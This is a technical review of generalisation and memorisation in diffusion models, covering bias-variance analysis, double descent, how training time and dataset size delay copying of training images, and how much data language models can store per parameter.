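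Bias is measured here by averaging scores, and Urfin and colleagues point out that the generated samples give a different result. If a model reproduces its training set, its output averaged over training sets is exactly the true distribution, so by that measure it has no bias and all its error is variance. The coin example showed the same sensitivity to the choice of mean. With unlimited copies and very large $p$, the average score in the solvable model is $-y/\Delta_t$, which is the score of a Gaussian with variance 0.18, whereas the noised data have variance 1. The geometric mean of many models that copy their training sets is a narrow peak at the centre, which resembles neither the data nor any one of the models.

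### Image networks

Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image diffusion, on CelebA photographs of faces reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. They varied the width of the networks and trained for two million steps with no explicit regularisation. They also gave each image a fixed set of noise draws, so the network had a definite set of targets to fit. This is an idealisation, because noise draws normally change at every step.

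With 2,048 images and eight noise copies, test loss fell as the network grew, rose to a peak where the training loss became very small, and then settled above its first minimum. The plateau was higher at lower noise levels. The loss summed over all noise levels had the same shape. This shape appeared only after long training, and the peak moved towards smaller networks as training continued.

Counting targets puts the threshold near $p=nmd$, where $p$ is now the network's total parameter count and $d=1{,}024$ is the number of pixels:

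$$2{,}048\times 8\times 1{,}024\approx 17\text{ million}.$$

The measured peak was roughly where the rule predicted, and it shifted as expected when the number of images or copies changed. Urfin and colleagues don't expect the rule to hold for every network, because the targets are strongly correlated and a convolutional network reuses its weights across the image.

Real training is much further from the threshold. With about 2,000 noise copies per image, the threshold for 2,048 images would be about 4.2 billion parameters, roughly 17 times the size of the largest network in the experiment. That network, which has 240 million parameters, would be past the threshold only with about 114 copies per image or fewer. In practice, larger unregularised networks are on the rising side of the curve, and people who train them will probably never see the second descent.

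To measure bias and variance, Urfin and colleagues trained ten U-Nets of each size on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with four noise copies. Variance fell after the peak, as in the theory. Bias rose as the networks approached the threshold, peaked, and then levelled off well above zero.

Nobody knows the true score of face photographs, so the experiment estimates bias by comparing the average prediction with the noise itself. This adds a constant that doesn't depend on network size, and makes bias look dominant at every size. To check that the bias curve keeps its shape without the constant, Urfin and colleagues repeated the measurement on a mixture of two Gaussians in 32 dimensions, where they could compute the true score. Subtracting the constant only shifted the bias curve down, and both bias and variance again levelled off above zero.

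A second difficulty may explain the peak in the measured bias, which the theory does not predict and the paper leaves unexplained. The average of ten networks still has a tenth of the variance of a single network, which adds to the measured bias. Unless the paper's estimate corrects for this, a tall peak in the variance would produce a smaller one in the bias at the same point.

All the image evidence for the second descent comes from networks far smaller than the best current ones, trained on a few thousand low-resolution pictures from one dataset. The rise before the peak has broader support, because other groups have found it with different data and methods.

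### Why other experiments found only a U shape

Farghly and colleagues report a U-shaped test loss with no second descent, which seems to contradict these results. Part of their case is a calculation for a linear score, $s(y)=AWy$, with $W$ again random and fixed. They average over the noise exactly, which corresponds to unlimited copies. Let $\rho=e^{-2t}/\Delta_t$ be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. For standard Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples, the squared error of the score per coordinate is approximately

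$$\frac{p-n}{d}\,\rho^2+\Big(1-\frac pd\Big)\quad\text{for } n<p<d,\qquad \Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\rho^2\quad\text{for } p\ge d.$$

Once $p$ exceeds $n$, each new feature adds a direction in which the training examples don't vary. Leaving that direction out adds $1/d$ to the error, while including it adds $\rho^2/d$ because the fitted slope there reflects only the added noise. At $t=0.1$, $\rho^2$ is 20.4. With 100 dimensions per example, the error is about 1 at $p=n$, 2.7 at $p=10n$, 10.5 at $p=50n$ and 20.2 from $p=100n$ onwards. The falling side of the U is barely visible because no model can learn much about that many dimensions from so few examples.

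The plateau is essentially the same height as the table's value for unlimited copies, 20.4, although the two models differ in architecture and amount of data. In each case the slope changes from −1 to $-1/\Delta_t$.

The formula also implies that adding features raises the error only at low noise. When $t$ is above about 0.35, noise outweighs signal, $\rho$ is less than 1 and every added feature reduces the error. Urfin and colleagues find something similar in the nonlinear model, where the best choice at $t=1$ is the largest model, with no penalty.

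The linear calculation couldn't have produced a second descent, because features beyond $p=d$ add nothing to what a linear score can represent. A separate experiment by Farghly and colleagues used nonlinear random features, but its models were too small to show whether a second descent occurs. With 20,000 examples in three dimensions and ten noise copies of each, the threshold would be near 200,000 features, and the largest model had 10,000.

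Their image experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained U-Nets with base widths from 2 to 128 on the first 1,000 images of CIFAR-10 for a million steps, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest training loss. As width increased, test error on 10,000 held-out images fell and then rose, while the samples went from poor to novel and then towards copies of the training images. Training used fresh noise at every step. If the batches held 128 images, a common choice, each image appeared with about 128,000 noise draws, and counting targets would put the threshold near 400 billion parameters. They also used dropout, which regularises the network a little by randomly switching off parts of it during training.

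The conflict therefore arises from different numbers of noise copies. For any fixed number, the unregularised model has a peak at $p=nm$ and a second descent after it. As the number grows, the peak moves beyond reachable model sizes, leaving the U-shaped curve that Farghly and colleagues found. This explains why George and colleagues saw a peak with one copy and none with infinitely many, and why Marion and Wu, who also drew fresh noise, saw no peak as their networks grew. Farghly and colleagues are right about ordinary training, but their broader claim that double descent doesn't occur in diffusion models is too strong.

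### Large models with regularisation

Extra capacity does harm only when the model is trained without regularisation. When Urfin and colleagues tune the ridge penalty separately for each size of the solvable model, test loss falls steadily as $p$ grows, with no peak and no plateau above an earlier minimum. For very large models, the best penalty increases in proportion to $p$.

In the example with unlimited copies, the best penalty reduces an infinitely large model's error from 20.4 to about 0.06. Without a penalty, the lowest error in the table is 0.24, at $p=n/4$. In the companion analysis of infinitely wide networks, bias does shrink with more data under the best penalty.

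For the U-Nets, Urfin and colleagues used early stopping instead of the penalty. With 2,048 images and eight copies, they stopped each network when its test loss was lowest. This minimum loss fell steadily as network size increased, and large networks stopped early beat every small network trained to the end. Farghly and colleagues also found, in experiments on CIFAR-10, that test error no longer grew with width when they used early stopping.

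Extra noise copies harm a large model trained to the end, but they help when the model is regularised by early stopping. With 16,384 images, the FID of the early-stopped networks improved as the number of copies rose and then levelled off, and the lowest test loss stopped improving at around 16 copies. With 2,048 images and only one copy, the faces were visibly blurred and the FID was about 100.

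FID did not follow test loss in every respect. Among networks stopped at their lowest test loss, FID still showed a double descent as size increased, first getting worse at about 1.8 million parameters. Urfin and colleagues found that the FID of the network at that size was still improving at the end of training, long after its test loss had begun to rise, so stopping at the lowest test loss had cut off most of the gain in FID. They suspect that choosing the stopping point by FID would remove the double descent, but they haven't tested this across sizes. Fewer than one in a thousand of this network's samples counted as copies under the one-third rule, so outright copying doesn't explain the later improvement. However, neither FID nor that rule can detect a milder drift towards the training images, so some of the improvement may have come from samples becoming less novel.

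## How training time and regularisation prevent copying

Early stopping prevents copying in large diffusion models because they learn to make good images long before they start to copy their training data. In 2025, two groups independently measured this gap and found that it grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

### Two time scales

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. For a network with 4 million parameters, FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of images. The share of copies, by the one-third rule, stayed at zero until about $300n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of training images, and then rose.

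| Training images | Good samples from (steps) | Copying from (steps) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 310,000 | 3 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | 12 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million | 98 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 60 million | 600 |

With fewer than about 333 training images, this network starts copying before it produces good samples. With 1,024 images, it made no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its samples were copies at 1.62 million steps. The last row extrapolates well beyond the experiments. Bonnaire and colleagues report that 2 million steps took about 50 hours on two high-end GPUs. At that speed, 60 million steps would take two months.

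The table shows that the size of the training set also limits copying. With 32,768 images, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that above some number of images, which depends on the network, copying never starts because the network lacks the capacity for it.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger models. They trained networks with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, every network produced copies, from 1% of samples with the largest training set to 100% with the smaller ones. The network trained on 16,384 images had produced no copies when its test loss began to diverge from its training loss, and its FID was best (5.4) at that point. The onset time also grew in proportion to $n$ for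 a diffusion model that fills in masked characters of text, and for the image generator Stable Diffusion when they trained it further on up to 8,192 captioned images.

The rule is accurate enough to be useful. Favero and colleagues used runs with at most 2,048 CIFAR-10 images to predict the onset time for 16,384 images to within 12%.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling the width of their U-Nets, which roughly quadruples the parameters, halves both the time to good samples and the time to copying. The ratio in the table stays the same, but comparing model sizes after a fixed number of steps is misleading. With 5,000 images and a million steps, the network in the table would stop before copying starts at 1.5 million steps, while one twice as wide would have been copying since step 750,000. Test loss could then rise with size simply because the larger network is further along in its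 training. This fits the finding by Urfin and colleagues that large networks do best when each stops at its own lowest test loss.

### Why example-specific detail comes last

When training is linear, as in a very wide network whose weights barely move, the error splits into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and after training time $\tau$ a fraction $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ of its error remains. A mode with a small eigenvalue therefore takes a long time to learn, about $1/\lambda$.

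Favero and colleagues split the empirical score into the true score and a remainder specific to the training set. The modes that make up the true score draw on all the data, so their eigenvalues hardly depend on $n$. The remainder is concentrated in a small ball around each training example, where the score points steeply inwards. Only a share $1/n$ of the noised training data falls in any one ball, so the average gradient pushes only $1/n$ as hard on the modes there. For an example-specific mode at noise level $\sigma$, they derive

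$$\lambda\approx C\,\frac{\sigma^{\nu}}{n},\qquad\text{so the time to copy is at least of order}\quad\frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}}.$$

The constant $C$ and the exponent $\nu$ depend on the network. For example, $\nu$ is 2 for random features.

Suppose a shared mode has eigenvalue 1 and an example-specific mode has eigenvalue $1/n$. By training time $\tau=4.6$, training has removed 99% of the shared error. With 1,000 examples, the model has learned less than 0.5% of the example-specific part, and with 10,000 examples, less than 0.05%.

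*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin et al.) connects this to the number of noise copies per example, $m$. When the number of examples, $n$, is much larger than the dimension, $d$, the modes that matter form two groups, with eigenvalues of order $nm/d$ and $m$. In the paper's units, a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes time $nm/(d\lambda)$ to learn, so the first group takes time of order 1 and the second takes time of order $n/d$. The slow group exists only if each example has more than one noise copy, which is why ordinary regression has no counterpart to it. In a test of whether these slow modes cause copying, a penalty aimed at them suppressed copying in U-Nets, which are far from the linear case that the theory covers.

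Bonnaire and colleagues trained on small sets using every image at every step, and copying still began after a number of steps proportional to $n$. When copying began, each image had appeared more often in the larger sets, so the delay was not caused by the network seeing each image less often. The theory predicts this, because each image contributes $1/n$ of the average gradient whatever the batch size.

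A model can start to copy before it has learned the true distribution. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. With five levels, a model needs around 10,000 examples to learn them all. A model given 1,024 examples learned the lower levels but kept breaking the rules of the two deepest levels until it began to copy. Stopping its training early therefore produced new strings with correct details but an incorrect overall structure.

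### Four sweeps on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu checked these predictions by varying one setting at a time. They trained U-Nets on the first 2,048 to 16,384 images of CIFAR-10, with 3 to 201 million parameters, batches of 16 to 128 images, and learning rates (which set the size of each training step) from $10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-4}$. They dated the start of copying to when test loss diverges from training loss. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this divergence happens some time before copies appear.

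They measured fidelity with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features of real and generated images onto many lines and compares the two sets of values along each line. They recorded the lowest distance before the onset.

| Increase in | Onset of copying, in steps | Best fidelity before onset |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Parameters | Sooner | Better |
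| Batch size | Sooner, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | Sooner, but less than in proportion | Better |

The batch-size result conflicts with the theory. If onset time is proportional to $n$ and inversely proportional to batch size, onset comes after a fixed number of passes through the data. Favero and colleagues instead found that, in small networks, onset came after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as with the full training set. The optimiser may explain part of the difference. Marion and Wu used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. When noise dominates the gradients, a larger batch reduces that noise and so makes the useful part of each update larger. But this effect grows only with the square root of the batch size, which gives a factor of 2.8 between batches of 16 and 128, whereas the observed factor was about 8, so the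 disagreement remains unresolved.

Marion and Wu were surprised that the distances from generated images to the training and test images stayed almost equal even during copying, whether measured by FID or sliced Wasserstein distance. The gap between training and test performance, the central quantity in classical theory, is therefore almost useless for detecting copying when measured this way, although the gap in denoising loss does grow.

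The second was a double descent over training time. Both FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance fell, rose and fell again, whether Marion and Wu measured them against training or test images. In between, the model had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the target. In regression, by contrast, the peak comes from fitting noise and appears only in the test error. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns to remove different levels of noise at different speeds, but splitting the loss by noise level showed no clear pattern. They point out a bump like this in the FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues, most visible with 1,024 faces, but saw none in similar experiments on ImageNet. Without a known cause, it is hard to tell whether the effect is general or depends on small datasets. Even so, the first minimum of FID can be a bad place to stop training.

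### Learning rate, target noise and architecture

Large learning rates can prevent training from reaching the perfect fit. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the displacement grows with each step, so training can't converge to that minimum.

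The perfect fit tends to be such a sharp minimum because the empirical score changes abruptly between training examples. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and 1, the best denoiser for the training set has slope $1/\sigma^2$ halfway between them. At $\sigma=0.2$ this slope is 25, while the correct slope is 0.96.

*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one-dimensional data and networks with one hidden layer, a learning rate above a threshold proportional to $\sigma^2$ prevents training from settling arbitrarily close to the empirical score when noise is low. In an experiment with ten training points in two dimensions, a learning rate of 0.05 led to near-copies of those points. A rate of 2 avoided them, but the samples resembled a single Gaussian fitted to the data, so with more complicated data the samples may be new without being faithful to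 the distribution.

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Even the highest learning rate in Marion and Wu's sweep, which was close to the point where training breaks down, only shifted the onset of copying. Higher rates improved fidelity before the onset, but the theorem can't explain that because it concerns where training ends up.

A different proposal relies on noise in the training targets. A noisy point could have come from several training examples, so the denoiser's target varies even when its input doesn't. Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization Through Variance* that this variation makes the learned score least certain between examples, and that sampling then fills in the gaps. In the two-point example, at $y=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the target is 1 with probability 0.73 and −1 otherwise. At $\sigma=0.5$, it is 1 with probability 0.98, so it varies much less.

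For images, the variation disappears at much higher noise. The earlier calculation for colour images at $\sigma=2$ gave a rival image a weight of about $e^{-96}$, so the target is practically certain. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise to image. The usual noisy target was almost identical to its exact average except at the start of sampling, where noise is very high. Training on the exact average instead produced samples that were about as good, and sometimes better, on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Target noise may matter in low dimensions, but this is strong evidence that it is not the main thing that prevents copying in image models.

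Bertrand and colleagues also found when a sample becomes new. They began sampling with the exact solution for the training set and then switched to the trained network. If they switched while $\sigma$ was 4 or more, the samples were as novel as the network's own. If they waited until $\sigma=1.5$, the result was almost identical to the exact solution's copy. The network must therefore depart from the empirical score while the image still looks like static. This is compatible with the account of slow modes, which assumes only that the noise is small compared with the distance between training examples, about 28 in the earlier calculation.

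A U-Net with 34 million parameters fitted the exact solution closely for 10 images and less well as the number grew to 10,000. This departure from the exact solution has been attributed to limited capacity, but a network that needed more training time would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show whether capacity or training time is responsible.

The third restraint is architecture. A purely convolutional network computes each output pixel from a patch of the noisy image and applies the same weights everywhere. It can only match patches, not whole images, so different parts of a sample can match patches from different training images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* attributes novelty to constraints of this kind. These constraints can't be the whole explanation, because the U-Nets of Bonnaire and Favero, which combine convolutions with attention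 layers that link distant parts of the image, did copy when trained for long enough. Marion and Wu kept the architecture fixed, so their sweeps don't show how much it contributes.

### Can capacity relative to sample size explain the results?

Marion and Wu say the ratio of capacity to sample size can't determine fidelity on its own. If it did, enlarging the network would have the same effect as shrinking the training set. In their sweeps, enlarging the network improved fidelity, while shrinking the training set made it worse.

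This rules out a single ratio, which the classical account never relied on. In the earlier Gaussian example, going from three parameters to ten reduced the error, and adding data would also have reduced it. Before they began to copy, Marion and Wu's networks behaved just like a model on the falling side of a U-shaped error curve.

The better argument comes from following one network over time. Its parameter count and training set stay fixed while it goes from generating new images to generating copies, so neither they nor any ratio between them can explain the change, and the explanation has to include training time. Classical statistics can account for this, since early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty in linear models, holding back the modes with small eigenvalues. The claim is therefore right about parameter count but too strong if it covers every classical notion of complexity.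 Capacity still matters, because it affects how soon copying starts and whether it can start at all.

### Is the absence of copying explained?

Marion and Wu consider this question largely settled because onset time grows in proportion to the dataset, so for large datasets it exceeds any reasonable training budget. The proportionality is well supported across images, text and several architectures, but the constant in front of the dataset size $n$ varies widely. It was about 300 steps per image for Bonnaire's network and less than 16 for Favero's half-billion-parameter networks. For Stable Diffusion, Favero and colleagues stopped after one step per image. The optimiser, network size and earlier training all differ, so the constant must be measured for each set-up.

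The margin may also be narrower than the argument suggests. Vastola cites a leading CIFAR-10 model with about 56 million parameters that was trained on 200 million samples, or 4,000 passes through the dataset. Favero's network, trained on 16,384 images, was already copying after 2,048 passes. The two networks differ a lot, and the comparison is less worrying if steps matter more than passes. This is one reason the disagreement over batch size matters in practice.

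A rule for the whole dataset also does not account for differences between examples. An image that appears 100 times among 10 million makes up the same share of the data as one image among 100,000, so by Favero's argument a model should learn it about 100 times sooner than an image that appears once. This would help explain why large image generators reproduce some duplicated pictures but copy little else.

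Even after duplicates are removed, models can copy some training examples sooner than others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar and found that the models copied strings built from common fragments first, even when every training string was unique. Before the models copied whole strings, they overproduced common fragments from the training set.

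To measure this, they compare the share of generated fragments that occur in the training set, $s$, with the share $f$ expected from fair sampling:

$$\text{excess reproduction}=\frac{s-f}{1-f}.$$

If 30% of all valid fragments occur in the training set but 44% of generated fragments do, the excess is 0.2, as if the model copied a fifth of its fragments and sampled the rest fairly. The model could do this without copying any whole training example. The same early bias appears in image models, which fits the earlier experiment where models drifted towards their own training faces while test loss was still improving. Early stopping can therefore stop a model from copying whole examples, but the model may still reproduce the most common parts of its training data too often.

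## How much data a model of a given size can memorise

A model's size, as well as its training time, limits how much data it can memorise. However long it trains, it can't reproduce a dataset that contains more information than its parameters can store. We can therefore test whether a model is overparameterised by comparing its capacity in bits with the information in its training data.

### Storage measured on random strings

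A language model that predicts a sentence well may have stored that sentence, or it may simply know the language. Morris and colleagues removed the ambiguity by using strings with no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens picked uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. If a trained model gives string $x$ the probability $q(x)$, it has stored

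$$704+\log_2 q(x)\ \text{bits}$$

about that string. They added this up over the training set, repeated the measurement with larger sets, and took the largest total as the model's capacity.

The models stored all of the small training sets, but the amount they stored levelled off as the sets grew. A model with 6.9 million parameters, for example, stopped at about 25 million bits. Models with 16-bit parameters stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter and models with 32-bit parameters stored 3.8, so doubling the precision added little storage.

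*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. It got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly.

Other experiments have measured lower capacities. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random binary strings, some of which appeared far more often than others. Storage again grew in proportion to parameter count, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They gave no credit for partly learned strings, and even in their longest runs the rarest string appeared only about 40 times. Repetition greatly affects how much a model stores. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite earlier work in which models stored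 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after 100.

How much a model can memorise also depends on where its parameters are. Tan and colleagues also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when added to the feed-forward layers and 2.03 when added to the attention layers. Parameter count is therefore a rough guide to storage even within one architecture.

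Basareh and colleagues dispute the proportional law itself. They trained small transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest model that could recall every fact. They used up to 40,000 training passes and searched extensively over training settings. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only with its logarithm. They attribute the proportional law to short training and poor tuning.

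However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a trained vector for every entity and relation and grows with the dataset. Random facts can't be compressed, and the remaining weights grow only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts, so at fixed precision these weights would eventually be too few to store all the facts. The result shows that a narrow model can retrieve many facts, but it doesn't show that storage per parameter grows without limit.

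### Language models and their training data

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 gigabits. The earlier comparison with a 7-terabyte training set did not establish how far the text could be compressed. The model's loss gives the compressed length per token. At a typical loss of 2 nats per token, 15 trillion tokens compress to about 43 terabits, or 1,500 times the model's capacity. Spread evenly across the tokens, that capacity would be 0.002 bits per token.

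Such a model is heavily underparameterised for its training set, despite its billions of parameters. Its capacity would match the data only if the training set had about 10 billion tokens, little more than one per parameter. It can still memorise a lot of text because it doesn't have to spread its storage evenly across the training set. At the same compression rate, its capacity of 29 gigabits would hold about 75,000 novels. Nguyen and colleagues mention production language models that can recite much of the first Harry Potter book.

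Morris and colleagues also found double descent when they kept the model fixed and varied the amount of data. On random strings, test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and then fell quickly once the data exceeded it. Random strings contain nothing to learn, so the loss fell only because the model stopped making confident wrong predictions and went back to assigning equal probability to every token.

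On 64-token pieces of web text, test loss likewise started to fall only once the data exceeded the model's capacity, at around 100,000 pieces. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store examples individually has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

Adding examples had a similar effect in linear regression. In both cases, the test loss improves as the dataset grows beyond the model's capacity. This improvement occurs on the underparameterised side of the threshold, so the result is not evidence that a language model would improve by becoming large enough to store its whole training set.

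The same experiments show when reciting text is evidence of memorisation. Models trained on very small sets always completed a piece of training text exactly when given its first half. With large sets, the success rate was almost as low as for text the models had never seen, and the remaining successes came from predictable text.

These models saw their data many more times than commercial models usually do. If the text runs lasted as long as the runs on random strings, each of the 100,000 pieces of text appeared about 20,000 times. Developers who run out of fresh text also repeat data, though fewer times. Repetition brings a model closer to a perfect fit without adding information to the training set. An 8-billion-parameter model could approach a perfect fit after many passes through 10 billion tokens, but not after processing the same total amount of fresh text.

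The theory in the earlier sections suggests two remedies, weight decay and averaging several models. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, much like the ridge penalty that removed the peak in regression and in the solvable diffusion model. Heskes's decomposition holds for any finite group of equally weighted models, so the normalised geometric mean of their predictions always does at least as well as the models do on average. But if all the models train on the same text, averaging removes only the differences caused by random starting weights and other chance events in training, and leaves anything that every model has memorised.

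### When storing examples gives the lower loss

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) predicts the size at which a diffusion model begins to copy its training data by comparing the training losses of two idealised models. The data come from a mixture of $K$ well-separated Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, each with variance $s^2$ in every direction. The trained model is the denoiser for a mixture of $M$ clusters with adjustable centres and a common width. It can represent the true distribution when $M=K$, and can place a cluster of zero width on each of the $n$ training examples when $M=n$.

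Their hypothesis is that training leads to copying when storing $M$ examples and ignoring the rest gives a lower training loss than the true denoiser does. Let $\psi$ be the signal-to-noise ratio at a given noise level. Compared with a denoiser that stores everything, the true denoiser has an extra loss of

$$\frac{d s^2}{1+\psi s^2},$$

which is the uncertainty that remains after observing a noisy point from a known cluster. The denoiser that stores $M$ examples does well on those, but returns the wrong example for the other $n-M$. Its extra loss is $C(1-M/n)\,ds^2$, where $C$ lies between 1 and 2. At a single noise level, the two losses are equal when

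$$\frac{M}{n}=1-\frac{1}{C(1+\psi s^2)}.$$

With $C=2$ and $\psi s^2=1.5$, copying gives the lower loss once the model can store 80% of the training set. Real training averages over many noise levels, but the threshold is still a fixed share of $n$.

In experiments with different numbers of examples, dimensions and clusters, copying began at about $M=0.8n$. Buchanan and colleagues chose the weighting of noise levels to match the measured thresholds, so the theory predicted only that the ratio $M/n$ would be constant, not its value. That prediction held in settings they had left out of the fit. Each cluster centre has $d$ numbers, so a model at the threshold has about 80% as many parameters as the training set has numbers. These models are Gaussian mixtures, so the same rule may not hold for a neural network.

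### Whether models trained on different data agree

One way to check whether a network copies its training data is to train it twice on different data and compare the outputs. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on pairs of denoisers trained on sets of face photographs with no image in common. Both networks in a pair started from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, they produced different faces, each a near-copy of one in the network's own training set. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, they produced almost the same new face.

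Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance between models. Their test doesn't measure bias, because two networks can agree and both be wrong. When the researchers trained networks on artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser should do, the networks kept some components that the best denoiser would have removed.

Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, turn agreement into a number. Suppose someone trains many models on different training sets, picks one at random and generates a single sample. The "model information" is how much that sample reveals about which model produced it. If $q_D$ is the distribution learned from training set $D$ and $\bar p$ is the ordinary average of these distributions, then

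$$\text{model information}=\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_D\,\|\,\bar p)\big].$$

A single toss gives about 0.10 nats of information about which of the two coin models, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, produced it. One sample is enough to identify the model when the models copy separate training sets.

Pai and colleagues connect this to bias and variance through the models' scores. There is also an exact identity for the reversed KL divergence:

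$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_D\,\|\,P)\big]=\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,P)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_D\,\|\,\bar p)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Model information is the variance term, which accounts for all the error of models that copy their training sets.

Nobody can compute $q_D$ for a diffusion model easily, but the score is available. At noise level $\sigma$, let $s_D$ be the score of one model and $\bar s$ the score of the average distribution. Then

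$$\text{model information}=\int_0^\infty \sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s_D(y)-\bar s(y)\|^2\big]\,d\sigma,$$

where $y$ is a noised sample from the model. The integral is infinite for copying models, so Pai and colleagues start it at a small positive noise level.

They trained U-Nets of four sizes on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For each combination of network size and training-set size, they trained four networks on separately drawn sets, used two to estimate the average, and compared the other two with that average. Model information was high and roughly constant for small training sets, fell over a middle range of sizes, and then approached a low floor, with the remaining gap shrinking in proportion to $1/n$. From the fitted curve they estimated a critical training-set size for each network, near the middle of the drop.

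| Parameters | Critical size (images) | Critical size / network width | Uncompressed bits per parameter at critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 350 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 20 million | 511 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 44 million | 673 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 83 million | 836 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Copying, measured by the one-third rule, affected half the samples at about a quarter of the critical size and had disappeared just above it.

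Buchanan's rule predicts that the critical size is proportional to the number of parameters, but here twelve times as many parameters raised it only 2.4 times. The most likely reason is training time, since every run with fewer than about 6,400 images lasted 10,000 steps. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time to copying is proportional to $n$ and halves when the width doubles, so in a fixed number of steps a network should be able to copy a set whose size is proportional to its width. The third column of the table is almost constant, as this predicts. The last column also suggests that the larger networks had unused storage. The critical sizes therefore probably reflect how much each network can copy in 10,000 steps rather than how much it can store.

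The fitted curve also shows how variance changes with size once copying has stopped. With 100,000 images, the part of model information that depends on the training set is about 11 nats for the smallest network and 18 for the largest. When all networks trained on the full ImageNet set, only random starting weights, other chance effects and estimation error remained, and the measured value was lower for larger networks, at 330 nats for the smallest and 218 for the largest. Neal and colleagues found a similar split as classifiers widened. On CIFAR-10, the part unrelated to the training set stopped falling at 20 million parameters, so its decline with size may not be general.

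When fitted only to the three smaller network sizes, the curve predicted the largest network's model information on 250,000 images to within 7% and its FID to within 15%.

### Sharp thresholds in solvable models

Pai and colleagues derived their curve from a model simple enough to solve. The data are standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and the learned distribution is a Gaussian with the covariance of the $n$ training examples. If $n<d$, the learned distribution has zero variance in $d-n$ directions, which are determined entirely by the training set. With $d=100$ and added noise of 1% of the data's standard deviation, model information is about 220 nats at $n=50$, 50 at $n=100$ and 2.6 at $n=1{,}000$. There is a definite threshold at $n=d$, because no zero-variance directions remain from that point on.

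In the networks, the fall stretched over more than a factor of ten in $n$. Pai and colleagues explain this by assuming that the data consist of many independent groups of directions, each with its own threshold. The assumption is convenient, but they don't derive it from how networks learn. It fits better than a single threshold, and on all four image datasets they tested, it also fit better than two curves with no theoretical basis.

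*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) analyses another solvable model. For each pixel, the model uses only part of the noisy image to infer which training example the image came from. It copies when that part carries more than $\log n$ nats about the training data, enough to identify one example among $n$. For 50,000 images this is only 10.8 nats, so a model can avoid copying a large dataset only if the part used for each pixel is quite restricted. Versions that use the neighbourhood around each pixel closely matched real networks early in training.

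A solvable model also exposes a weakness in the agreement test. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, study the same kind of Gaussian model, but give the data extra variance $\beta$ in one direction, which represents the main hidden factor. They track three quantities as $n$ grows:

- The similarity of a sample to its closest training example falls roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n/n}$ in high dimensions. It is about 0.30 with 100 examples and 0.04 with 10,000.
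- The similarity between the outputs of two models trained on different data rises smoothly. It is 0.72 at $n=d$ and 0.94 at $n=4d$.
- The models' estimates of the main factor are unrelated to it until $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, and then start to improve abruptly.

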